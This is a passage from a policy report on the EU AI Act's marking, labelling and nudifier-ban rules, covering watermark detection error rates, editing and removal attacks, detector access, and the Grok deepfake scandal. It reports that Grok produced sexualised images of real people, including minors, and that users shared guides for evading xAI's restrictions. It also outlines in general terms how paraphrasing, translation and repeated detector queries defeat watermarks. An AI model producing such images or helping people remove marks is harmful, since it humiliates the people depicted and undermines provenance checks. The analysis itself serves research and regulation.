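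Puccetti reaches a similar conclusion and describes a conflict between two of the criteria. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can rewrite a harmless answer into an offensive one that still appears to come from the provider. A digital signature prevents this because any change to the text invalidates it, but that also makes it useless once somebody has edited the text. Interoperability is also difficult because each company's detector needs that company's secret key, and sharing the key widely makes the watermark easier to forge. Some methods let anyone check a watermark without being able to forge it, but they are less robust.

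Compliance is still possible despite these findings, because the law requires only what is technically feasible. But free-form text has no second compulsory layer to make up for the watermark's weaknesses.

Text from models that people download and run themselves is even harder to watermark, because users can delete the green lists or the tournament from the software, just as they can delete a separate image encoder. Souverain recommends more research on marks inside the model. One method includes watermarked text in the training data, so that the model learns to write with the same pattern. Puccetti cites research in which marking 5% of the data was enough for detection, and other work that needed only 1%. Another method, GaussMark, makes small random changes to some of the model's weights.

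Removing such a mark takes further training, which requires powerful hardware that most users don't have. But the signal is weaker than that of an ordinary watermark, so the detector needs a longer text. The developer also has less precise control over how the mark affects the writing.

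## How reliably marks can be detected

If a detector finds a mark, that is evidence that a particular company's AI system produced or processed the content. If it finds none, a person may have made the content, but an AI system may also have made it without adding a mark, or with a mark that the detector can't read or that has since been lost.

OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that a "not_detected" result doesn't rule out that another company's model generated the content. Anthropic lists six reasons why Claude's output might carry no detectable mark, including heavy editing and file conversions that strip the metadata.

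A mark doesn't prove that AI produced everything in a file either. If a photographer has Claude convert a genuine photograph to another format, the new file can carry a Claude mark. Someone may also have changed marked content or combined it with other material.

Other tools need no mark and look for signs that AI made the content, such as typical phrasing. The Code of Practice calls this forensic detection. Its accuracy depends on how far AI content differs from human work. OpenAI withdrew its text detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. The European Commission considers forensic methods too immature to meet the legal criteria, so the Code leaves them optional.

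### How often a flag is right

Detectors miss some marked content and sometimes report a mark in content that has none, which is a false positive. Even when both error rates are low, about half of the reported marks can be false positives if marked content is rare.

Suppose a platform runs a detector on a million posts. The detector catches 95% of marked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 10% of the posts are marked, it correctly flags 95,000 and wrongly flags 9,000, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% are marked, it correctly flags 9,500 and wrongly flags 9,900, so only 49% are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

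$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of posts that are marked, $d$ the share of marked posts that the detector catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate.

| Posts that are marked | Marked posts caught | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
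| 10% | 39% | 1% | 39,000 | 9,000 | 81% |
| 1% | 39% | 1% | 3,900 | 9,900 | 28% |

The last two rows use the detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured for Google's open-source text watermark at 200 tokens. The third row shows the benefit of a stricter detector, but a provider that raises the threshold to avoid false positives will usually miss more marked posts.

Clean results need similar care. Suppose that, in the first row, 200,000 of the 900,000 unmarked posts came from AI systems that add no readable mark. The detector would return about 896,000 clean results, and about 203,000 of those posts, or 23%, would be AI-generated.

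A positive result is more likely to be correct when a journalist checks one suspicious picture than when a platform scans everything, because the suspicious picture was more likely to be artificial in the first place. A school that scans every essay is closer to the platform's position. In 2024, OpenAI said it was withholding a text watermark it had built, partly because of the number of texts that would be wrongly flagged at scale. It has since introduced a text watermark called textGrain, which its help page connects to the AI Act's marking requirement.

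These calculations matter much less for signed metadata, because a valid signature hardly ever appears by accident.

### Who may use a detector

Signatories of the Code can provide the detectors that the marking duty requires by publishing a specification from which anyone can build one, supplying software, or running an online service. If the general public may see the content, the detector must be available to them. A company whose output stays within a limited group of professionals can restrict access to that group.

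Access to the detector is normally free. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run. But regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free access with no limit on requests.

The detector must show whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can download a digitally signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the content, so they can later prove which file they checked. The provider may use uploaded content only for detection, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately afterwards. If the provider replaces the detector, the new one must still recognise older marks.

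The main exception is for plain text. Signatories may restrict their text detectors to verified experts until better methods are established, because text watermarks are less reliable. Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, newsrooms and universities, and to some business customers who need to check their own output. Anyone can use Anthropic's separate tool for files. OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs.

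The restriction reduces the harm from false positives. But a watermark is the only compulsory mark in plain text, so members of the public currently can't check whether an email came from Claude. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) also point out in *Watermarking* that providers have an awkward incentive, because a less reliable detector gives them a better excuse to keep it private, and they decide how much to invest in improving it.

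### One tool for several companies

Any tool that supports C2PA can already read another company's signed metadata. Watermarks are harder to read because a detector needs the right key, and Anthropic says its own key can't show whether another company's AI wrote a passage.

Companies have made more progress with images, video and audio. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, after more than a year of limiting it to selected testers. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site detects SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with support for Apple to follow. OpenAI adopted Google's watermark despite their rivalry, according to an overview by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

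One detector can serve these companies because they all use SynthID. It won't find a watermark made with unrelated technology, so finding no watermark can't prove that a file is human-made, as Rijo (2026) emphasises in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google bars bulk queries on the site, but as a signatory of the Code, it has to offer journalists, researchers and the other privileged groups another way to make unlimited requests.

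The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Signatories can choose among four approaches:

- a standard access method that lets one tool send queries to several companies' detectors and interpret the answers
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs and any other signatory can join
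- another solution that works comparably well

Checking a text with many detectors increases the risk of a false alarm. If someone checks an unmarked text with 20 detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and treats any positive result as proof, that risk is about 18%, assuming the detectors' errors are independent. Delbianco and colleagues argue that anyone who uses several detectors should decide in advance how to correct for this. A signpost avoids much of the problem by showing which detector to use first, but it is another mark that editing could destroy.

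### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Even unedited text can escape detection. Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of their 200-token prose samples and 56% to 59% of their 400-token samples, with a false positive rate of 1% in both cases.

Editing weakens the signal faster than one might expect. In SynthID-Text, the score of each token usually depends on the token itself and the four before it, so changing one token can spoil five scores. If an editor replaces a random share $\delta$ of the tokens, the share of scores that remain intact is about

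$$(1-\delta)^5$$

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the scores intact, and replacing 20% leaves 33%. The detector can't separate the spoiled scores from the intact ones, so the spoiled scores dilute its average. Delbianco and colleagues show that the length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the share of scores left intact. A text with 10% of its tokens replaced must therefore be about 2.9 times as long as an unedited one to give equally strong evidence, and a text with 20% replaced must be about 9.3 times as long.

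In a computer simulation of a simplified, one-round version of SynthID-Text, the detector had to catch 95% of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 1%. It could still do this with about 8% of the tokens replaced in a 1,000-token text, and about 20% in a 4,000-token text. A provider that wrongly ignored the spoiled scores would have claimed a tolerance of 36% for the longer text.

The simulation used artificial word probabilities instead of real language and scattered the changes at random. A person who rewrites one paragraph and leaves the next alone would spoil fewer scores for the same number of changed words. So the percentages are a rough guide to light editing, but they don't apply to paraphrasing, which changes sentence structure as well as words.

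Paraphrasing with a second AI model substantially weakens text watermarks, according to the research that Nemecek and colleagues review. Translation does more damage, and in 2024 tests by He and colleagues it reduced detection almost to chance. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but that a full rewrite will, which is consistent with this research.

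The Code nevertheless lists paraphrasing and translation into another language and back among the "typical processing operations" that marks should survive. Signatories have to achieve this only as far as is technically feasible, which for plain text may not currently be very far. The Commission's Guidelines also exempt AI translation from the marking duty. Someone could therefore put a chatbot's English article through a separate translation tool and get a Portuguese version with no readable mark, without either company necessarily breaking the law.

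### Languages, speakers and kinds of text

Average detection rates can hide large differences between languages or groups of people. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven major watermark benchmarks: three for text, two for images, and one each for video and audio. Only the audio benchmark, AudioMarkBench, reported results by language or group.

AudioMarkBench tested speech in 25 languages and compared results by sex and age. After some alterations, detectors wrongly found a watermark in women's speech more often than in men's. Detectors also missed marks in Georgian and Esperanto at unusual rates with some combinations of watermark and alteration. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues found no published study of whether image watermarks work equally well across groups of people or artistic traditions.

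For text, the clearest evidence concerns people who write in a second language. Xie and colleagues compared essays by native and non-native English speakers who had used AI only for permitted grammar corrections. The AI changed more words in the non-native speakers' essays, so those essays contained more of the watermark and were more likely to trigger the detector.

The detector is correct that AI chose some of the words, but this doesn't prove that the student broke the rules. If a school that allows grammar tools but punishes AI-written essays treated the result as proof, it would wrongly accuse more non-native speakers, even though every student followed the same rules. This could become a practical problem because the Code guarantees schools access to text detectors.

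An older, similar-sounding finding is that forensic detectors wrongly flag non-native writers because these writers' vocabulary is more predictable. Watermark detectors don't test for predictable vocabulary, so that particular bias doesn't directly apply to them.

Detection can also vary by language because of how the software divides text into tokens. Many models keep common English words whole but break words in other scripts into several pieces. A Greek or Bulgarian text may therefore reach the Code's 200-token threshold with fewer words than an English one. More tokens don't necessarily make the watermark easier to detect, because the later pieces of a word are often predictable.

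Predictable writing weakens the signal in any language. Delbianco and colleagues simulated more and less predictable texts, all about 1,600 tokens long and with 15% of their tokens replaced. Their method gave no clear answer for 52% of the more predictable texts, compared with 5% of the less predictable ones. A provider that reports only the length of its test texts therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

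### Determined attackers

Ordinary editing damages a mark by accident, and someone who wants to remove it can keep trying until the detector no longer finds it. A "strong" watermark is one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the content noticeably worse. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved that no such watermark can exist.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a version of the content is still good, and can produce altered versions that often are. Roughly speaking, a text has many acceptable versions, and most of them don't carry the mark. An attacker who can move from one acceptable version to another will eventually reach an unmarked one.

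The theorem doesn't show that every watermark is easy to remove, or that most people would bother. Producing and judging many versions may take more effort than the deception is worth. The assumptions are also harder to satisfy for some content than for others, but they will probably become more realistic as AI models get better at producing and judging versions.

A second result applies even without an attacker. Sadasivan and colleagues showed how far any detector can separate AI text from human text. On the scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation), the detector's performance can't exceed

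$$\frac{1}{2}+D-\frac{D^2}{2}$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two kinds of text differ statistically, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If $D$ is 0.3, for example, no detector can do better than about 0.76. A watermark raises $D$ by making the AI text more distinctive, but editing lowers it again.

Attackers can also forge a mark to discredit a genuine recording. Even without an attack, editing can leave a file with a watermark and signed metadata that contradict each other. Users of a detector then need to know which of the two it found.

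The Code requires signatories to test their marks against copying, removal, regeneration and modification, choosing threats that are plausible for the type of content. It also encourages limits on the number of requests to a detector, because an attacker can use an open detector to check whether an attempt has worked. The public has legitimate reasons to use the same detector, so providers have to balance access against security.

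Advertisements for watermark-removal tools are poor evidence of what attackers can achieve. The EBU says only that internet users have created tools that "claim" to remove SynthID watermarks.

### Can outsiders check the companies' claims?

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek and colleagues argue that the lack of any way to check how well watermarking works is a bigger problem than watermarking itself. Article 50 doesn't require companies to use a shared test, accept an independent audit or provide a detector that they don't control.

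Companies' results are hard to compare without a shared test. One company could report a 95% detection rate for long essays with a 5% false-positive rate, while another could report the same detection rate for short messages with a 0.1% false-positive rate. The second detector would be far better. Existing benchmarks also differ in text length and false-positive rate, as well as in the edits and attacks they include.

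A person whose writing a detector wrongly flags may also have to rely on the company that flagged it. The company sets the threshold, decides who can use the detector and handles any dispute. Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Companies release pairs of outputs with and without the watermark, and detectors that report a score as well as a verdict.
2. They disclose how strong the watermark is and when they switch it off.
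3. Accredited auditors inspect the secret keys and the detector's error rates.
4. Everyone uses an agreed test that reports results by language and type of content.
5. Companies provide a common way to submit text to their detectors.

A company could carry out the first two on its own. Detectors already calculate a score, and producing the pairs mainly requires switching the watermark off for some outputs. The other three need cooperation or new institutions.

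In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) studied 49 bills, laws and official papers from the United States and the EU, published between January 2022 and January 2025. They similarly argue that every technique for making AI content identifiable has important limits, and that government action could help bring about independent assessment.

The Code contains more safeguards than Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge. They say that it commits signatories to detection systems but specifies none of the missing safeguards. However, signatories must test their marks under realistic conditions before launch and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on content of different lengths and subjects, including unmarked content, and as far as possible use material that was not used to develop the system. Regulators can request the documentation and access to the detector.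 The interoperability deadline also covers much of the fifth remedy.

The critics are right about the main gaps, however. The Code sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require separate results for each EU language. Companies can test against their own benchmarks for now and don't have to involve independent experts. The Commission could impose common rules if it found the Code inadequate, but it has already assessed the Code as adequate.

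The complaint that companies control the detectors is fair for text watermarks but weaker for signed metadata, which anyone can check with an independent tool. Google's website checks for several companies' watermarks, but it is still a company-controlled detector.

### A method for limiting false positives

Delbianco and colleagues propose a more precise way to report what a text detector finds. Their method limits the false-positive rate by comparing a disputed text with texts whose origin is already known:

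1. The provider collects marked and unmarked texts similar to those it expects to check, with the same language, length, subject and amount of editing.
2. The detector gives each one a score, and then scores the disputed text.
3. If hardly any unmarked texts score as high as the disputed one, the method rejects the possibility that it is unmarked.
4. If hardly any marked texts score as low, it rejects the possibility that it is marked.

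For the third step, the method calculates

$$p_0=\frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of unmarked texts in the collection and $k$ is the number that score at least as high as the disputed text. Suppose the provider has 999 unmarked texts and four of them score that high. Then $p_0$ is 5 divided by 1,000, or 0.5%. If the provider has set a limit of 1%, the method can reject the idea that the text is unmarked. If 30 had scored that high, $p_0$ would be 3.1% and it couldn't.

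This limits false positives because an unmarked text from the same population is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of ranking high enough for the method to wrongly reject "unmarked". The provider needs at least 99 unmarked texts for a 1% limit to work.

The provider chooses a separate limit for missed marks. Delbianco and colleagues set it at 10% in their simulation because they considered a false accusation worse than a missed mark. The two comparisons can lead to four results.

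| What the comparisons leave possible | Report | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Only marked | Watermark supported | Evidence of this provider's mark |
| Only unmarked | Watermark not supported | No proof that a person wrote the text |
| Both | Inconclusive | The score fits either origin |
| Neither | Inconclusive | The score is unusual for both, so the provider should look for a cause, such as a changed model |

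In the simulation, the method wrongly found a watermark in 0.9% to 1.1% of unmarked texts, close to the 1% limit. These are averages over 60 collections, each with 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts. The rate for a single collection typically varied by about half a percentage point, so a provider that reports only the 1% limit would overstate that figure's precision.

The method tends to return an inconclusive result when the evidence is poor. With 10% of the tokens replaced, it confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens, and about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the watermark in 90% of marked texts.

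The comparison texts have to match the disputed one. When Delbianco and colleagues compared edited texts with unedited ones, the share of marked texts that the method wrongly reported as unmarked rose from about 10% to between 80% and almost 100%. In practice, a detector often can't determine how much someone has edited a text. Delbianco and colleagues propose that it return "inconclusive" for texts outside the conditions the provider has tested, but it would first have to identify those texts.

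The limit on false positives doesn't solve the base-rate problem either. With a 1% limit, the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of unmarked texts on average. But if only 1% of all texts are marked, about half the flags could be wrong, as in the example of the million posts. Delbianco and colleagues therefore insist that a report must never present its score as the probability that AI wrote the text.

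The proposal calls for three kinds of record based on the method. Before launch, the provider would publish a certificate listing the languages, text lengths and edits it had tested, including those where detection failed. Each check would produce a signed report giving the error limits and the detector version. The provider would then monitor the results and recalibrate after any significant change to the model. The Code already requires signed results and repeated testing, so the main additions are the explicit error limits and the published test conditions.

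This would give regulators specific claims to test, whereas the Code sets only a general requirement of low error rates. The provider would still choose the comparison texts and the standard it has to meet. The proposal lets an independent assessor see confidential material, but it doesn't create a body to do the assessments, and the Code leaves outside testing up to each company.

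## What marking does about deepfakes and why nudifiers were banned

Even a perfect detector can only show that AI made or altered a file. There was little doubt of that in the scandal that preceded Parliament's vote to ban nudifiers, because the pictures came from a social network's own chatbot. They humiliated the people they showed, whether or not anyone believed they were real.

### The Grok scandal

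In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that users needed only a picture and a few words to undress children or put them in sexualised positions, and that some results showed them suffering physical harm. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people depicted. Users worked from ordinary photos posted online, so anyone with a public profile picture could become a victim.

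The scale is uncertain. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images made with Grok and spread on X at 23,000 or more, and links the figure to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The article doesn't explain how the group arrived at it. Any such estimate depends on judging the ages of the people shown and deciding which sexualised pictures count as illegal abuse material. The figure also excludes images of adults.

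X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors. xAI also announced technical restrictions on image generation that month.

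Those restrictions didn't end the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. People were publicly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. xAI hadn't removed the deepfakes, but their presence alone doesn't prove that Grok was still making such images in June, since old ones can stay online for months. In its stock market filing, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million.

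Vergnolle blames weak safeguards. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, based on internal documents, while the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, by an outside estimate. In lawsuits, plaintiffs in the United States accuse xAI of omitting standard protections and, much more seriously, of training Grok on child abuse material.

The main EU case is the Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In France, prosecutors suspect that Elon Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle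 cites.

Much of the DSA case may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

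### What members of Parliament said

Before the ban, no single EU law specifically prohibited nudification. According to Euronews (2026), the EU dealt with it mainly through rules on content, privacy and transparency. The article quotes Michael McNamara, Parliament's co-lead on the bill, on the "big lack of legal certainty until now". In the June debate, McNamara said the apps' victims were "overwhelmingly women" and that the apps were meant to humiliate, degrade and objectify them. The other co-lead, Arba Kokalari, mentioned the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material at the end of a speech mostly about cutting red tape.

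Many members had a personal reason to care. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reports that Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told the chamber in October that deepfake pornography websites had targeted 60 members, mainly women. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Greens/EFA group in Parliament, cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. Neither figure is specific to Grok, and they suggest that legislators were responding to a wider trade in such images, of which Grok was the most visible example.

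### Three legal tools

The AI Act now has three tools that can apply to a deepfake.

| | Marking, Article 50(2) | Labelling, Article 50(4) | Prohibition, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Provider | Deployer | Provider and deployer |
| What it covers | AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text | Deepfakes and some published text | Realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person; child sexual abuse material |
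| What it requires | A mark that software can read | A notice that people can see or hear | Keeping such systems off the market and not using AI to make such material |
| Does consent matter? | No | No | Yes, except for child sexual abuse material |
| Someone making a fake at home | The provider must still mark it | No duty | The ban applies to the provider, not to this person |

The ban took effect on 2 December, the same day as the marking deadline for older systems, and its maximum fine is more than twice the maximum for breaking the marking rules (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

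The European Commission stresses in its Guidelines that meeting the transparency duties doesn't make a system or its output lawful, so a nudifier would still be illegal even if it watermarked every picture flawlessly.

### What counts as a deepfake

The act's labelling duty for images, audio and video applies to deepfakes, which it defines as content that resembles something that exists and falsely appears authentic. The European Commission adds that the resemblance must be close, and that the "entities" in the definition are animals and other living things.

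Deployers have to consider who is likely to see the content. If that includes children or elderly people who might take it for real, this can be enough to meet the test, even if an average viewer wouldn't be fooled and the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Deployers don't have to predict every later repost, and a company that shows a video only to its subscribers needn't treat it as if the whole public would see it.

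The definition of a deepfake covers more than fake celebrities. The Commission's examples include a video of someone who looks like a politician giving a speech, the cloned voices of a podcast's presenters, and an advertising picture that makes a product look better than it is. The Commission doesn't count a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or a cartoon of a historical event.

This definition fits sexual images poorly because it depends on deception. A website that openly advertises AI-generated nudes could argue that its pictures aren't deepfakes and need no label, because no visitor believes they are real. The ban rules out this argument. Under recital 12 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, material is realistic if it depicts the person's face, voice or body credibly, however unrealistic the setting, so the ban can apply even when nobody is deceived.

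### Labels, satire and platforms

A deployer's label has to be easy to notice, so the Commission doesn't accept one buried in a menu or the terms of use.

Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose deepfakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a film with a digital replica of a dead actor doesn't need a caption across the actor's face. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so a work whose nature is unclear to its audience needs the ordinary label. A video that both informs and entertains needs it too.

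An altered picture that mocks a politician's decision can qualify as satire, but one that simply shows a celebrity doing something that never happened can't. Even satire must respect other people's rights, including data protection, so calling a sexual fake a joke wouldn't make it lawful.

The AI Act places no labelling duty on a private individual who posts a deepfake for personal reasons, or on a platform that only carries other people's content. But Article 35 of the DSA lists prominent markings on deceptive fakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks. The article covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software. The Commission says a platform can also be the provider of an AI system built into it. X could therefore have duties under both laws if it counts as Grok's provider under the AI Act.

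### From Parliament's exemption to the final test

The ban that Parliament proposed in March would not have applied to systems with "effective safeguards" that prevent users from creating non-consensual intimate images.

Some exemption was necessary because many general image generators could produce a nude picture if nothing stopped them. But the word "effective" made it hard to tell whether a provider would lose its exemption if one user in a million got past the filters.

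The final law gives a fuller answer. The new point (ba) in Article 5(1) covers audio as well as images and video, and paragraph 1a bans providers from supplying a system in only two situations:

- Generating or manipulating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

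An app sold for undressing people in photographs falls under the first rule, even if it has filters that block a few requests. The second rule is for general tools. It clearly covers an image editor that removes a woman's clothes on request and does so again the next day. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a one-off result that nobody can repeat, although the law doesn't define the word.

A model that can make such pictures only after a user retrains it is probably outside the ban, since retraining is presumably a significant modification. But anyone who retrains the model and offers it to the public as a nudifier becomes the provider of a banned system. Releasing the system as open source doesn't avoid the ban, because the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices.

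Recital 12 of the amending law lists possible safeguards, such as removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting people report abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is more forgiving than the article's wording, "reliably prevent", so one successful evasion shouldn't make a system illegal. But the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, including ways around its filters. The provider's duties depend partly on how it released the system, since an open-source developer can't repair copies that others have already downloaded.

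Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A design studio that generates a nude by accident hasn't broken it, and neither has one that uses a poorly protected generator to make landscapes.

The Commission's interpretation of the ban isn't final. It opened a consultation on draft guidelines the day the ban took effect, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that comments are open until 8 January 2027. For now, providers have to judge for themselves how much prevention is enough.

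### Consent, intimate parts and children

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. Posting holiday photographs therefore doesn't count as consent to an undressed version, and the same applies to someone who posed nude for a photographer and is then shown in an AI-generated sex scene.

An app that makes intimate pictures of consenting adults can still be legal. Its provider needs a way to get the depicted person's consent and show that it was given, and a checkbox where the user promises that the person agreed would hardly be reliable.

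The ban is narrower than what most people would call a sexualised image. It covers depictions of the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, and of sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover a realistic fake of a colleague in underwear if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening, although such a fake could be almost as humiliating. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover every picture in the Grok scandal. It also excludes cartoonish bodies and people nobody can identify. Under paragraph 1b, brightening an existing nude photograph doesn't count as manipulation, because it doesn't expose more of the person.

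A separate point, (bb), bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive. The ban has no exception for consent and applies even if no child is identifiable. Recital 11 confirms that the concern includes wholly synthetic material. Parliament's summary of its March position didn't mention such a ban.

Point (bb) doesn't apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence. The legislators' examples are police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. Without this exception, a developer could hardly check whether its filters work.

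### Would the ban have stopped Grok?

As users described it in January 2026, Grok would very likely have failed the final test. A photograph and a short instruction repeatedly produced the prohibited images with no technical modification, even though undressing people wasn't Grok's only purpose. Whether it would still have failed after the restrictions is less clear. If the circumvention guides worked and xAI knew about them, it had to act on them once the ban applied. The old images on its website are weaker evidence, because paragraph 1a concerns what a system generates and how the provider prevents it.

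Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the DSA. The objection is strong for X, which already had a duty to assess and reduce such risks. It is weaker for the many small websites that only offer nudification, because the DSA's risk duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation counted just over six million EU visits in October to the ten leading nudifier sites combined, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

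The same study found nine of the ten still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed. One afternoon is too short to test a new law, but these operators had known the date since the summer. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudifier tools, presumably because app stores and advertising are easier to control than anonymous websites.

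### A classmate, a phone call and a candidate

A pupil uploads a photograph of a 15-year-old classmate to a nudifier site and sends the result to a group chat. The site must mark its output, but an operator that ignores the ban is unlikely to add a watermark. If there is a mark, it can prove to the school and the girl's parents that she never posed for the picture. It could also lead the police to the company that made the system, which may have records of the user.

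None of this removes the picture from her classmates' phones. The pupil has no labelling duty, and a "made with AI" caption would do little to help the girl anyway. The ban addresses the source of the harm by making it illegal to offer the site. It doesn't apply to the pupil, who isn't a deployer, so any case against the pupil has to rest on national law. The amending law still allows criminal prosecution and preserves the girl's rights to her image, privacy and dignity.

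In the second case, a fraudster clones a woman's voice from an online video and phones her father to ask for money. The company that supplied the voice generator has to mark the audio. But the father hears only a familiar voice in distress, and he would think of running a detector only if he were already suspicious. The mark would protect him only if his phone or network checked calls automatically, which Article 50 doesn't require. If he recorded the call and the mark survived the phone line, the mark could later help the police identify the service the fraudster used.

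A fraudster who regularly makes money from calls using an artificial voice probably counts as a deployer and so, in theory, should disclose at the start of each call that the voice is artificial. Nobody planning a fraud will comply. The nudifier ban covers audio only if it is sexual. Article 5 also has an older ban on seriously harmful manipulation, which might apply to a tool built for scams but not to an ordinary voice generator. These calls are mainly dealt with under criminal fraud law.

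In the third case, a deepfake of a candidate admitting to taking bribes appears two days before an election. Marking is most useful here, because the damage depends on people believing the video. If the mark has survived, a platform can detect it and warn viewers, and the candidate can point to a detector's result instead of just denying the confession. Journalists can check the file within minutes.

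A rival party or its advertising agency also has to label the video if it made it, but a supporter who made it at home doesn't. If the program that generated the video didn't mark it, or someone removed the mark, the detector finds no mark, and people who want to believe the confession may present that as proof that it is real.

The nudifier ban doesn't apply to this video, and a general ban on fake videos of politicians would be hard to justify because it would also catch satire. The legislators defended the nudifier ban as a narrow restriction on free expression, limited to realistic intimate material made without consent. If the fake showed the candidate in a sex scene, the ban would apply. A mark could then help show that the scene never happened, but the candidate would still have to campaign while strangers shared the video.

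### How much protection does marking offer?

The best argument for marking is that it works without anyone finding the person who made a fake. It covers fakes made by private users, and software can check millions of files, which human moderators can't. It also doesn't restrict lawful speech such as parody, and the audience may never notice the watermark. Many people who make fakes will use the easiest popular service and won't remove marks they don't know about, so even partial coverage could expose many carelessly made fakes.

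Proof that a picture is fake can matter to victims of sexual deepfakes too. If someone anonymously sends a teacher's employer a fake nude picture of her, she has good reason to want a detector to confirm that she never posed for it.

The best argument against relying on marking is that the people who do the most damage are the least likely to mark their fakes. They can choose a nudifier that ignores the law or run a model on their own computer. When a detector finds no mark in one of their fakes, people may be more likely to believe it. Meanwhile, responsible companies pay to watermark millions of harmless images, such as birthday cards.

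A more basic objection to relying on marking for intimate images is that a non-consensual nude abuses the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. Marking only helps people recognise the fake. X knew without a watermark that its own chatbot, Grok, had made the pictures, but that knowledge didn't protect anyone.

The objection is convincing for sexual images but much less so for fraud and elections, where deception causes the harm. Even there, marking helps only if someone checks the mark before the fake does its damage.

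## Compliance and enforcement

### Who signed the Code

By 18 November 2026, two weeks before the deadline for older systems, 266 organisations had signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission (2026) lists 103 signatories for the marking section and 219 for the labelling section, so 56 signed both. About 190 had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recently founded companies.

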